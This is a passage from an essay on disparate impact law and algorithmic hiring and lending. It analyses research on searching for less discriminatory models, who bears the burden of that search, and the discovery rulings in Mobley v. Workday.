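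The monitor found that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate than white applicants. It then looked for alternatives by trying different subsets of the inputs and adjusting the settings that control training. It used the uncertainty in Upstart's performance measure to decide which alternatives performed well enough. An alternative within 10 points of the original's average score fell inside a 68% uncertainty range, and one within 20 points fell inside a 95% range. The monitor reasoned that a model inside the range was probably good enough for the business if Upstart could not be sure its own model would perform better.

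One alternative significantly reduced the gaps for Black and Hispanic applicants and stayed within the narrower range. Another reduced them more but stayed only within the wider range. Upstart declined to adopt the monitor's approach, saying it would unacceptably compromise accuracy. The search had taken almost two years, and Upstart had replaced the model by then. The case is good evidence that alternatives exist in commercial lending, but it did not settle how much accuracy a lender must give up.

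### A search that can also fail

A lender accused of not looking hard enough for a better model has difficulty defending itself, because failing to find one does not prove that none exists. Gillis and colleagues designed a search that can rule out a better model, but only among linear models, which add up weighted features and approve anyone whose total exceeds a cut-off.

Their program minimises the disparity subject to two limits. The alternative may exceed the lender's model by no more than a chosen tolerance in the share of good borrowers it refuses, and likewise in the share of defaulters it approves. They set separate limits because a lender may lose much more from a default than from turning away a good customer, so two equally accurate models can have very different effects on profit.

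The program marks the decision on each applicant as correct or mistaken. It searches the possible weights, ruling out groups of them that cannot beat the best model found so far. It also calculates a floor, the smallest disparity that any linear model could achieve on those records. If the floor is close to the lender's current disparity, the lender has good evidence that no linear model would do much better, though a different type of model might.

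Gillis and colleagues tried this on three public datasets, two about credit and one about income. They used 60% of the records to train ordinary models, 20% to search for alternatives and 20% to test the results. They ran 18 audits, examining two types of model on each dataset under three sets of conditions, including tighter lending and a fall in repayment. They measured disparity as the difference between two groups in how often the model refused qualified people, rather than in overall selection rates. The groups were men and women, except in the larger credit dataset, where they were people with short and longer credit files.

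On the records used for the search, the alternative had a smaller gap in every audit. In 14 audits the program proved that no linear model could do better. On the test records the gap was still smaller in 15 of the 18. These are the test results for one type of model, logistic regression, under ordinary conditions. In each cell the original model comes first and the alternative second:

| Dataset | Disparity (percentage points) | Qualified people refused | Unqualified people approved |
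|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit, 10,459 people | 10.2 → 2.3 | 51.2% → 52.1% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German credit, 1,000 people | 6.9 → 4.7 | 42.4% → 20.9% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Income, 32,561 people | 4.7 → 4.3 | 84.1% → 82.8% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The FICO result is impressive, but the alternative made slightly more mistakes of both kinds. The German alternative approved nearly twice the share of defaulters, so no lender would call it equally effective. In all 12 audits of the two credit datasets, the alternative exceeded its limit on bad loans when tested on new records. Across all 18 audits, only three alternatives seem to have stayed within both limits.

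This happened partly because the program fitted each alternative to the same records it then used to compare the two models, while the original had been fitted without them. Gillis and colleagues warn that a lender should treat a discovered alternative as a reason to rebuild its model, not as a ready replacement. A plaintiff who offered only the first set of results would have shown that a search was worthwhile, but not that the lender had refused an equally effective model.

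### Four limits and what to do about them

In *Fundamental Limits in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas explain why results like these can mislead. They identify four limits on the search and suggest a way to deal with each. They develop the first three further in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2024).

**Gains on one sample may not hold for new people.** By the time of a lawsuit, the plaintiff may have the records the firm used to build its model and the results for people later assessed with it. She could propose a rule that selects exactly the people in the old records who succeeded and all of the later applicants. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the first set and no disparity on the second, but it would be useless. More plausible models can also fit old data too closely, and no formula separates them cleanly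 from good ones.

Laufer and colleagues therefore suggest asking whether a court could reasonably *project* that the alternative would be at least as accurate, and significantly less discriminatory, on new people. If the two models are of the same type, measuring both on representative data is usually enough. A much more complicated alternative deserves more suspicion. They would judge whether the firm did wrong using only the data available before it deployed the model, though a court deciding what the firm should do next might use all the available data.

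They also tested whether gains from simple retraining would hold on other records. On a standard income dataset, they repeatedly drew 100 versions of a model, chose the one with the smallest gap on one set of records and measured its gap on another. For a random forest, which combines many decision trees, the gap fell by about one percentage point and usefulness rose slightly. For a single decision tree, the gap fell by 4.5 points and usefulness did not fall significantly. For logistic regression, the gap fell by less and usefulness fell significantly. On the much smaller German credit dataset, they found no significant improvement.

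Even when the method worked, it often missed the fairest model. The random forest chosen from 100 resampled versions was the fairest on new records only 37% of the time. A firm that searches in good faith will therefore sometimes reject a model that later proves less discriminatory, and Laufer and colleagues argue against punishing the firm for that.

**Accuracy and base rates limit how far the gap can close.** The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome the firm wants. As the call-centre example showed, even a perfect model leaves a gap when base rates differ. Laufer and colleagues measure usefulness as

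U = TPR − λ × FPR

where TPR is the share of good candidates selected, FPR is the share of bad candidates selected, and λ is the relative cost of a bad selection. They prove that a model with no disparity and at least the same usefulness exists, in principle, whenever the current model's U is no higher than

U* = 1 − min(n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋) × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of good and bad candidates, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the groups' base rates. Group 1 has the higher base rate.

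In that example, with base rates of 0.6 and 0.4, U* is 0.8 if λ is 1. The firm could reach that value by starting with a perfect model and rejecting 200 of Group A's 600 stayers. Both groups would then have 400 people selected, and the model would still be 90% accurate. The earlier imperfect model selected 75% of stayers and 25% of leavers, so its U was 0.5, well below the threshold.

An employer therefore can't defend an ordinary, fairly inaccurate model by saying that different base rates make the whole gap unavoidable. But a plaintiff can't get an alternative model from the theorem, because it assumes someone who already knows which people will stay and can move the mistakes around freely. A real developer has only the applicants' features. Laufer and colleagues use the theorem to reject a general excuse, and leave it to testing to show whether a workable model exists.

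**Finding the best model can be computationally hard.** Even with full information about the population, deciding whether any model has a smaller gap at the same usefulness is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. The proof relies on subset sum, the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to an exact target. Choosing which kinds of applicant to accept so that the selection rates balance exactly can be just as hard.

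But the law does not need an exact balance. Laufer and colleagues show that, given full information, a firm can efficiently get as close to the best answer as it likes. They suggest that an alternative should count only if it improves on the current model by more than a trivial amount. A firm that came close enough to the minimum would be safe, and one that missed a large improvement could not use computational difficulty as an excuse. Their guarantee doesn't cover ordinary training on a limited sample, although other researchers have developed effective methods for several types of model.

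**A smaller gap can leave the protected group worse off.** The usual definition protects the firm's interests and is based on how many people are selected, not on whether selection helps them. Suppose a lender approves 300 of 1,000 applicants in a protected group, and 290 repay while 10 default. An alternative model approves 400, of whom 345 repay and 55 default, with no change in approvals for everyone else.

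If the lender gains one unit from each repaid loan and loses one from each default, its total from this group rises from 280 to 290. The gap in approval rates narrows by ten percentage points. But if a default hurts a borrower three times as much as a repaid loan helps them, the group's total benefit falls from 260 to 180, so the alternative harms the people it was supposed to help even though it meets the formal definition.

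The remedy is to require that the alternative also leave borrowers no worse off. Checking this doesn't require knowing exactly how much a default costs them. Because the measure of benefit is linear in that cost, an alternative that helps borrowers at both the lowest and highest plausible costs also helps them at every cost in between. The alternative in this example would fail the requirement if a default cost borrowers more than about 1.2 times the value of a repaid loan.

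A similar problem arises when a model is less accurate for one group. Caro and Nelson (2024), in *The Arity of Disparity*, imagine a lender that uses a weighted coin toss for applicants with no credit history, most of whom belong to a minority. The approval rates match across groups, but creditworthy minority applicants depend on luck for approval. They propose limiting the gaps in both approval rates and accuracy. Caro and Gillis (2024), writing with Scott Nelson, used a simulated lender to show how regulators could balance the two. Limiting both gaps would protect borrowers better than limiting the approval gap alone, but regulators would have to decide how much each gap matters.

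### Comparing three models

Suppose an employer tests three models on 2,000 past applicants, 1,000 from each of two groups. Each model selects 680 people.

| Model | Accuracy | Mistakes | Selected from Group A | Selected from Group B | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In use | 80% | 400 | 400 | 280 | 0.70 |
| Second | 80% | 400 | 368 | 312 | 0.85 |
| Third | 79% | 420 | 354 | 326 | 0.92 |

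The second model satisfies every definition based on accuracy, if its results are real. The third model fails if the tolerance ε is zero and passes if ε is one percentage point.

The law sets no numerical threshold for what counts as a less discriminatory alternative. Black and colleagues found that some courts require an alternative to be "equally effective" or "equally valid", while others require only that it be comparably effective. Black and colleagues prefer the looser reading for employment cases because Congress rejected the reasoning of *Wards Cove*. In 2020 the housing department required an equally effective alternative without materially greater costs, but it dropped that requirement in 2023.

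To see what one percentage point means, suppose that 680 applicants would do the job well. The current model selects 480 of them and the third selects 470, so the employer would get ten fewer good workers out of 680 hires. A call centre might hardly notice, but an airline choosing pilots certainly would. If the judge cannot tell whether the difference matters, the plaintiff normally loses. A court that accepted only equally effective alternatives would probably reject the third model, while one that asked for comparable effectiveness could well accept it for a call centre.

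The Upstart monitor's method would favour the plaintiff here. Chance typically moves an accuracy figure of 80% by about 0.9 points on a test of this size, so a one-point difference could easily be noise. But setting the tolerance this way makes it easier to call two models equivalent when the test is smaller. With only 200 test applicants, even a model that was 75% accurate would fall within the 95% range around 80%. It would be better to base the tolerance on the practical cost of the extra mistakes and report the uncertainty separately.

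The evidence that the second model is less discriminatory looks weaker if the plaintiff's expert picked it from 200 candidates using this same test. Chance typically moves an impact ratio of 0.70 by about 0.045 on this many people, so even if none of the candidates was really fairer than the model in use, the highest of 200 independent results would be around 0.83. A ratio of 0.85 is only slightly higher.

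That calculation probably exaggerates the danger. All the candidate models scored the same people, so their results would tend to rise and fall together, making it less likely that one would look better by chance. The solution is to test the chosen model once on applicants whose data was not used to build or select it. If the ratio on another 2,000 people were 0.83, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.73 to 0.94. The plaintiff would then have good evidence of a real improvement, though not of its exact size. The employer should face the same test if it claims that its own search found nothing better.

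### Why opacity matters little here

An expert can compare the three models without explaining any of them, by giving each one the same applicants and counting whom it selects and how often it is right. The employer's model need not even be available. Gillis, Meursault and Ustun point out in *Less Discriminatory Alternatives*, a summary of their method, that an auditor needs only the existing model's accuracy and disparity figures, not the model or its training data.

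The auditor needs suitable records of her own, including people's features, group membership and outcomes. Outcomes are the hardest to get, even when the model is perfectly transparent, because an employer never learns how well the people it rejected would have done. An alternative model that selects different people may therefore look better or worse than it is. Caro and Nelson suggest three ways for lenders to get the missing outcomes: look at how applicants repaid other loans, use results from competitors that accepted them, or approve some applicants by lottery.

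Opacity still matters a little when the two models are of different types, because a court may doubt that a pattern nobody can explain will last. But the same doubt applies to an employer's model if it is opaque, so it does not obviously favour either side.

### Language models

Most research on these searches concerns models that a firm trains itself. An employer that screens résumés with a commercial language model usually can't retrain it, but it can change the instructions, choose another version or vendor, or move the cut-off score. Each combination of these choices is a separate possible alternative. The formal definition doesn't require the alternative to have different weights, so better instructions for the same model could qualify.

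The earlier experiments with names and job adverts suggest that this search could be worthwhile. An employer that tried five prompts with each of four vendors would have 20 systems to compare. As with the 200 candidates, it would then need to test the system that looked fairest on new applicants, to check whether it was fairer or had only looked that way by chance.

Hays and colleagues briefly suggest using their stopping rule to choose among randomly sampled prompts. The rule assumes that each candidate comes independently from the same process. That assumption holds for prompts drawn at random from a fixed set, but not when an engineer rewrites each prompt after seeing how the last one performed. Hays and colleagues leave that kind of search to future work. An employer would also have to repeat its search whenever the vendor updated the model.

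Usefulness may be harder to establish than disparity. A call centre that trains a model to predict retention has a figure for how well it predicts, which an alternative must match. An employer that asks a chatbot to rate applicants may never have checked whether the ratings predict anything. If so, the plaintiff has no measured U to match, and the employer should already have trouble proving business necessity.

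## Who must look for the less discriminatory model

Where the law recognises less discriminatory alternatives at all, the rejected applicant usually has to find one. To do so, she would need an expert, computing time and records that she does not have. A company that trains dozens of versions of a model, however, can check each one for disparities with little extra work.

### Title VII and the word "refuses"

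At the third step of a Title VII case, the plaintiff must prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists and that the employer "refuses to adopt" it. In *Gillespie v. Wisconsin* (1985), rejected applicants for state personnel jobs argued that the state could have used a multiple-choice test instead of long written answers. The federal appeals court in Chicago rejected the argument because the applicants had no data on how such a test would perform.

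The word "refuses" raises a timing problem. Suppose an employer starts using a model in 2024, a rejected applicant sues in 2025, and in 2026 her expert builds an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity. The employer could hardly have refused that model in 2024, because it did not exist yet.

In *Adams v. City of Chicago* (2006), a case about promotions to police sergeant, the same appeals court asked whether the city had "refused" the alternative, in the past tense. On that reading, the employer in the example would probably win. King and Wang, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Less Discriminatory Alternative*, call the change of tense a leap of faith. They think Congress may instead have imposed a continuing duty to use the least discriminatory practice, or meant that an employer can refuse at any time until judgment. The expert could then hand over her model during the lawsuit, and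 the employer would refuse it by continuing as before. King and Wang take these readings seriously even though they work for Littler Mendelson, a firm that represents employers.

Allan King had earlier defended a narrower rule in a 2019 article with Matthew Scherer and Marko Mrkonich. They argued that plaintiffs should win at this step only if the employer "actually considered and rejected" the fairer model, since no employer can be sure of finding every such model. They still thought a court could reasonably order the employer to switch models for the future. Black and colleagues, who discuss that article, would also hold the employer liable for the past unless it had made a reasonable search. Both sides therefore accept that a model built for a lawsuit can change what the employer does next, but they disagree about whether it can help people the employer has already rejected.

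The obvious weakness of the 2019 rule is that an employer can avoid rejecting a fairer model by never comparing models. The statute's wording creates a similar incentive to wait. If the employer adopts the model as soon as the plaintiff's expert produces it, the employer has not refused it, and the claim based on that alternative probably fails. The plaintiff might not even recover what she paid the expert, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckhannon* (2001) that a defendant's voluntary change of conduct does not entitle the plaintiff to legal fees.

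### Housing and credit

The Department of Housing and Urban Development's (HUD) 2013 rule also assigns the third step to the plaintiff. HUD reasoned that neither side would then have to prove a negative. On 14 January, HUD (2026) proposed removing the rule, and a later HUD notice still described the removal as a proposal. According to NCSHA's *HUD proposes rescission of disparate impact rule*, HUD's reason is that courts, rather than a federal agency, should interpret disparate impact liability under the Fair Housing Act.

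Removing the rule would not change the Act, but the courts' own precedents conflict. Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026), written when the rescission was only a proposal, notes that whether the burden returns to the plaintiff depends on the court. Before 2013, the appeals courts in Philadelphia and New York expected the defendant to show that no less discriminatory alternative was available, while several others put the burden on the plaintiff. The New York court switched in 2016 because HUD's rule required it to, and without the rule it would have to decide whether to switch back. Although the proposal is meant to reduce regulation, it could therefore leave some landlords with more to prove about their screening software.

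In lending, the official commentary on the federal rules also seems to put the burden of finding a less discriminatory alternative on the plaintiff. The Federal Reserve suggested in 1994 that a lender whose scoring system caused a disparity should have to show that no such alternative was available, but it dropped the idea the next year after objections. Courts have rarely had to decide who bears this burden, and Oxford Law Blogs (2024) described the less discriminatory alternative requirement as largely overlooked in both lending cases and regulation. A regulator is less likely to settle the question now that the CFPB has moved against disparate impact.

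### Age claims have no third step

An older worker cannot win an age discrimination claim just by showing that the employer could have used a fairer model. In *Smith v. City of Jackson*, the city had given proportionally larger raises to police officers with less than five years' service, who were mostly younger, to match pay in nearby forces. The Supreme Court held that the city had based its decision on a reasonable factor other than age, so it did not matter whether the city could have achieved the same goal with less harm to older officers.

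In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the laboratory had its managers score employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills, added points for years of service, and laid off those with the lowest totals. Of the 31 people it laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old. The Supreme Court sided with the older workers on the burden of proof, holding that an employer in such a case must persuade the court that the factor it relied on was reasonable, not merely offer some evidence.

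If an expert for the age collective in *Mobley* built a version of Workday's software that was just as accurate but had half the age gap, it would not establish liability under the age statute. Under Title VII, such evidence would nearly satisfy the third step. The collective's better hope is that Workday will fail to prove a reasonable factor, which is harder to prove when the model is opaque.

The expert's model might still be useful evidence. The EEOC's 2012 regulation on this defence listed several considerations, including whether the employer had assessed the effect on older workers and what it had done to reduce the harm. An employer that never looked would have a weaker defence than one that did, though it would not lose for that reason alone. Title VII does let the plaintiffs in *Mobley* use the third step for their race and sex claims.

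### The case for moving the burden

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) argues that courts should ask what reasonable steps the defendant took to find a less discriminatory model, not whether the plaintiff can offer one. Its legal argument is based on the word "necessity". On its reading, a model with a large disparity is not necessary if a reasonable search would have found an equally good model with a smaller disparity.

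HUD's worry about proving a negative has less force here. A fairer model very probably exists, so the practical question is how much effort the firm should spend looking for it. Under the proposal, the firm would have to show where it had looked and why it had stopped, rather than prove that nothing better existed.

The firm is also much better placed to look. Developers compare candidate models anyway, so they can check for disparities before launch with far less work than an outsider would need to repeat the comparison later. A plaintiff would need the model, the training data, the performance measures and the developers' record of their choices, if they kept one.

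Black and colleagues set out four things that a firm would need:

- a way to collect or estimate applicants' race, sex and other protected traits
- tests for disparities before launch and while the model is in use
- a search for alternatives, with a record of why the firm ended it
- a procedure for deciding when to adopt an alternative, and for putting it into use

A firm could not use money already spent on a discriminatory model as an excuse. How far it had to search would depend on the cost of each method, the evidence that the method works and the severity of the disparity. Even if the search was reasonable, the plaintiff could still try to prove at the third step that the firm had missed a less discriminatory model.

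Much then depends on what counts as reasonable, a standard that Laufer and colleagues also consider unavoidable. Black and colleagues report that FairPlay, a company that tests lenders' models, found no suitable alternative in 100 searches but found some that were both accurate and fairer when it ran 300. A lender that stopped at 100 could have truthfully reported that it had searched and found none.

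### Do the older cases support a duty to search?

Black and colleagues admit that no court has ruled on their proposal, but they say it would require no radical change in the law. Their best early precedent is *Robinson v. Lorillard Corp.* (1971), in which a federal appeals court held that a practice is a business necessity only if no acceptable alternative would serve its purpose equally well with less racial impact. Three other appeals courts had followed *Lorillard* by 1974. In *Albemarle* (1975), the Supreme Court put the burden of showing an alternative on the plaintiff, without saying that *Lorillard* was wrong. It did so only in passing, since the employer had already lost at the second step.

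Lamber (1985), in *Alternatives to Challenged Employee Selection Criteria*, emphasized that silence. She acknowledged that most courts put the burden on plaintiffs, but argued that evidence of an alternative could also undermine the employer's justification. For instance, if a simpler test picks equally good workers, a court may doubt that the employer's reason for using its own test is important enough. Her argument about what alternatives can prove is sound, but it does not establish that the employer must look for them.

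The 1991 Act is a bigger obstacle than Black and colleagues suggest. It covers business necessity and alternatives in separate clauses, and it requires the "complaining party" to demonstrate the alternative. If employers had to disprove every alternative to show business necessity at the second step, the alternatives clause would be almost redundant. A duty of reasonable search avoids this problem, because a reasonable search can miss alternatives that the complaining party could still demonstrate. But the court in *Lorillard* asked whether an acceptable alternative existed, not how hard the company had looked for one, so the case is an imperfect precedent for this milder duty.

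Two later cases support Black and colleagues more strongly, because an appeals court decided both after the Act. In *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993), a pizza company's ban on beards excluded many Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving difficult or impossible. The court said the company had to prove that no effective alternative would avoid a similar impact, and the company could easily have allowed a medical exception. In *EEOC v. Dial Corp.* (2006), the same court expected a company that used a strength test to show that other measures could not produce the same results. These cases support making an employer answer for obvious alternatives, but offer less support for requiring it to train 300 models.

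The closest match to a duty to search is in the *Uniform Guidelines*, which tell employers to investigate suitable alternatives when they validate a test and to make "a reasonable effort to become aware" of them. Against such a duty, King and Wang cite *Furnco Construction v. Waters* (1978), in which the Supreme Court said that Title VII does not require the hiring method that considers the most minority applicants. But *Furnco* was a disparate treatment case, which weakens the objection. The EEOC's plan to rescind the Guidelines is a greater threat. Without them, a judge could still read a duty to search into "necessity", but that would extend the precedents.

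### A competition between models

Fagan (2025), in *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions*, accepts that complex models have made less discriminatory alternatives more expensive for plaintiffs to produce. He would still leave that burden with plaintiffs, provided they get data for testing. He argues that a defendant in charge of the search also decides when to end it, and will stop early if searching is expensive or discrimination is profitable. A court would often have to examine the algorithm and the data closely to decide whether the defendant stopped too soon, which is also expensive.

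Fagan would prefer a competition between the two sides' models. Someone sets aside test data resembling the defendant's applicants, and ideally neither side sees it until both have built their models. The winner is the model that achieves the legitimate goal with the least "proxy power", which is roughly how much its inputs rely on standing in for a protected trait. In his example, a bank predicts defaults from changes of surname and the number of joint accounts. If neither input helps predict defaults once a statistician adds marital status, both were only proxies for divorce.

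The defendant's model can remain a black box. Fagan suggests that class actions, lawyers who take a share of the winnings, or a philanthropist could cover the plaintiffs' costs.

Fagan is right about the incentive to stop early, and hidden test data would deter plaintiffs from building a model that works only on the test. But plaintiffs would also need data to train their model, and he seems too optimistic about public datasets. No public dataset is likely to show which recruits stayed at a particular call centre. He also imagines a committee that considers 300 managers for promotion and rejects all 25 who are over 40, and he lets the plaintiffs win by producing a fairer algorithm. After *Smith v. City of Jackson*, producing a fairer algorithm would not win an age case.

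*Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (Cen, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to reduce the resources a plaintiff needs to look for a less discriminatory model. Her expert trains as few as seven small models, measures the trade-off between error and disparity, and uses a formula to predict that trade-off for a model as large as the defendant's. If the defendant's model has a much larger disparity than the formula predicts for its level of error, an equally accurate model with less disparity should exist. The defendant would have to disclose the size of its model, the amount of training data and a small sample of that data, but not the model itself.

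Cen and colleagues have tested the method only on synthetic data, and it may not satisfy Title VII even if it works on real applicants. Courts reject hypothetical alternatives, and an employer can hardly be said to have refused an alternative that exists only as a point on a graph. The method could be more useful for challenging a firm's claim that it searched properly for a less discriminatory model.

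### Why employers have not searched

King and Wang found between 40 and 50 cases in which plaintiffs tried to prove a less discriminatory alternative, and the plaintiffs lost every one. This is their strongest evidence against the present arrangement. In *Erdman v. City of Madison* (2022), the court accepted that another fitness test might exclude fewer women from the fire service than the city's own. The plaintiff still lost, partly because switching would require a further study and the city's test had predicted well who would complete the training academy.

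*Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) points out that the law gives firms a theoretical incentive to search for a fairer model, since somebody else might find one and hold them liable. King and Wang's list of past cases suggests that employers don't have much reason to fear this. But the list may overstate how hard future cases will be for plaintiffs, because many of the plaintiffs on it proposed exams or procedures that were much harder to test than a model.

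King and Wang agree with Black and colleagues that plaintiffs are the wrong people to conduct the search, but they emphasise a different obstacle for employers. Title VII forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex. Chicago's fire department once kept separate promotion lists for Black and white firefighters because it feared a disparate impact suit, and an appeals court held that this broke the law. An employer might therefore have to adopt an alternative that a plaintiff proposes, but risk a suit from white or male applicants if it adopts the same alternative unprompted. The Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) made the fear of such a suit more reasonable.

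King and Wang propose constraining training so that the program considers only models that, on past records, select women at a rate no lower than their share of the current workforce. They say this is not a quota, because the limit applies only during development and does not guarantee how many women the model will select later. That is only partly reassuring, since the employer has still built a numerical target for one sex into the training.

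The search that Black and colleagues prefer looks safer because it uses race and sex only to compare finished models. But the employer still chooses a model partly for its effect on different groups, so a duty to search would be fairer to employers if the law also explicitly allowed them to act on the results.

### Four ways to divide the work

The proposals combine into four possible arrangements:

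| Arrangement | Who pays for the search | Who holds the information | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff proves an alternative | Plaintiff or her lawyers | The firm or its vendor | Secrecy, and waiting to be sued |
| Plaintiff proves an alternative, with guaranteed access to the model and data | Plaintiff, though the firm pays for disclosure | Both sides | Good experts, and models that survive outside testing |
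| Firm produces a record of its search; plaintiff must still prove an alternative | Firm first, then plaintiff | Mainly the firm, but the plaintiff sees the record | Searching and keeping records, even if the search is half-hearted |
| Firm persuades the court that its search was reasonable | Firm | The firm, which has to reveal enough to win | Searching until further effort is plainly not worthwhile |

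FairPlay's experience shows how much the choice of rule could matter. Suppose a lender has made 100 searches without success, and another 200 would find a fairer model. If the plaintiff has to prove that a fairer model exists but has no guaranteed access, probably nobody will make the other 200. With guaranteed access, her expert could make them, if she can afford one. If the lender only has to produce a record of its searches, its 100 failures would return the burden to her, but she could see where it stopped. If the lender has to persuade the court, it must explain why it stopped, which would be hard if each search cost a fraction of a cent. The judge could check that explanation against the stopping rule that Hays and colleagues devised.

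Making the firm persuade the court would probably uncover the largest number of fairer models, and it is roughly what Black and colleagues propose. But it depends on the most contestable reading of the 1991 Act. It would also be hard on a small employer that bought its software and knows nothing about how the vendor built it, unless the employer could rely on the vendor's search.

Requiring the firm to keep a record of its search and give the plaintiff access looks like the better compromise under the present statute. The plaintiff's expert could see from the record where the firm had not looked, and use the access to look there. The plaintiff would still have to prove the alternative, as Congress said. But the compromise would do little for people who cannot pay an expert, and nothing for people the model rejects before anyone sues.

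### What lenders and their monitors have done

Lending has come closest to a duty to search in practice, mostly because of pressure from regulators. In 2015 and 2016, the CFPB took action against the finance arms of Honda and Toyota for letting car dealers add to customers' interest rates, a policy it called discriminatory. In each case, the agency itself identified three alternative policies, so no borrower had to propose one, although all three would have reduced the lenders' revenue.

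The agency later addressed models. In 2023 its officials called rigorous searches for alternatives a critical part of complying with fair lending law. In its 2024 fair lending report, the agency said it had directed lenders to develop a process for considering a range of less discriminatory models. But it had issued no detailed public guidance on how to search, and consumer groups were still asking for it in June 2024.

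The Upstart monitorship came close to testing what happens when an outsider with access to a firm's model searches for a fairer one. The monitor found fairer models, even after ruling out any that would create a new disparity for another protected group. It would probably have recommended one if Upstart had not changed its model.

The search was slow even though Upstart had volunteered for it and nobody was suing. A plaintiff suing a hostile employer or lender could easily take longer, and by then the defendant could say it had stopped using the model. Access alone would not solve this, which is a good reason to make firms search for a less discriminatory model before launch.

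Upstart and the civil rights groups deadlocked over accuracy, but they agreed that regulators should explain how lenders ought to identify, assess and adopt less discriminatory models.

Even a lender willing to search may lack the information it needs. Federal rules require mortgage lenders to collect applicants' race and sex, but generally forbid lenders to ask for them in other consumer lending. A company making personal loans usually has to estimate race from information such as surnames and addresses. If those estimates are poor, it may choose a model that narrows the estimated gap between racial groups more than the real one.

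## Getting the data, the model and the reasons

Anyone looking for a fairer model needs applicants' records, and a plaintiff needs many of the same records just to prove a disparity. This is why Kim and Eisler, who defend disparate impact law, call the law "starved of the information it needs".

Kim and Eisler describe two barriers. First, many applicants don't know that an algorithm handled their application, and those who suspect it can't tell which program in the chain did what. Second, even an applicant who knows sees only her own result, while a prima facie case requires everyone's results, broken down by race or sex. Courts have added difficulties over standing, trade secrets and vendors' liability, but Kim and Eisler call these "secondary" because much algorithmic discrimination is never discovered.

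That may well be true of the cases nobody files, but it fits *Mobley* less well. Derek Mobley identified Workday as the vendor in February 2023 and got past its motions to dismiss. In November 2026 Workday could still say that the plaintiffs' data contained no ages. By then the plaintiffs were held back more by procedural rules that limited what Workday had to hand over than by a failure to notice something.

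### Obstacles that more information would not remove

A plaintiff in federal court must have standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 people whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses seek damages over the flags. A rejected applicant can usually show a concrete injury because she lost a chance at a job or a home, but someone who complains only that a company secretly scored her may not be able to.

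Arbitration clauses are a bigger obstacle. Some employers put them in the application form, as Circuit City did in a case the Supreme Court decided in 2001. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Court held that employers can require workers to arbitrate their claims one at a time. Proving a disparity takes statistics about a group, so an applicant who must proceed alone has to pay for those statistics to win compensation for one person, usually with less access to documents. These clauses do not bind the EEOC, but the agency has backed away from disparity cases.

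An applicant also has only 180 days to file a charge under Title VII, or 300 in most states. If she learns two years later that a model screened her, she may be too late.

Vendor liability has proved less of a problem, at least in Judge Lin's court. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) notes that she refused to treat Workday as an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates, but accepted that Workday could be its customers' agent. The choice of defendant still affects who has to produce the evidence.

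### What a plaintiff can ask for

A plaintiff normally cannot demand documents until her complaint survives a motion to dismiss, so she has to make her claim plausible from public information. Mobley used the timing of his rejections, and Mary Louis used what she knew about SafeRent's inputs. Marketing material, published audits and general statistics about differences between groups can also help.

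Discovery comes next, and each side can demand material that is relevant, not privileged and worth the cost of producing. For the first step of an impact case, she needs the model's decisions and each applicant's group. For the later steps, she will also want validation studies, training data and a way to run the model. The federal rules let a party test or sample electronic material as well as read it, so her expert could feed the software the same applications under different names without understanding its code.

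The vendor will probably object that the model is a trade secret, but a judge can still order disclosure under a protective order that limits who sees the material. Typically only outside lawyers and experts may look, and they may have to read source code on a computer with no internet connection. Selection rates by race reveal little about how a model works, so secrecy is a weak reason for withholding them. Protective orders are a bigger problem for later plaintiffs, because if one expert finds a fault and the evidence stays sealed, the next applicant has to start again.

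### The *Mobley* discovery rulings

In his first requests, Mobley asked for the group membership data that Workday had used to evaluate bias. Workday answered that "no such data exists", and Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler accepted this in a discovery order of 19 May 2025. Yet Workday had tested Candidate Skills Match for bias, which requires some information about groups. Workday may have estimated group membership, or the request may have described the wrong records.

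Some of the plaintiffs' ignorance was their own lawyers' fault. Beeler asked for further argument about Workday's internal audits and its customers' applicant data, but Mobley's lawyers never filed it. The Northern District of California's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026) also records that the lawyers received Workday's customer list in October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any customers by mid-January, and that they seem to have left whole volumes of documents unopened for months.

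Beeler ruled on 29 May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she refused the two most important requests.

Judge Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests. The plaintiffs had argued that privilege covers conversations with lawyers, not code and data that engineers produce. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, they lost because Workday's lawyers had chosen the data for the tests, the purpose was legal advice, and Workday had not sent the results to any regulator. Beeler relied on an earlier case that distinguished raw data, which is not privileged, from a lawyer's choices about how to compile and analyse it.

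Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler held that this did not waive the privilege. Houston Harbaugh, which advises defendants, warns that a company could lose the privilege if it used favourable results to defend itself in court. So an employer that wants credit for searching carefully for fairer models may have to disclose the search, including any unfavourable results.

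The Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects some of a lender's tests of its own compliance, but only if the lender corrects any likely violation it finds. The privilege in *Mobley* has no such condition, so a company can learn from its lawyers' tests that a model has a large disparity, keep using the model and keep the results confidential.

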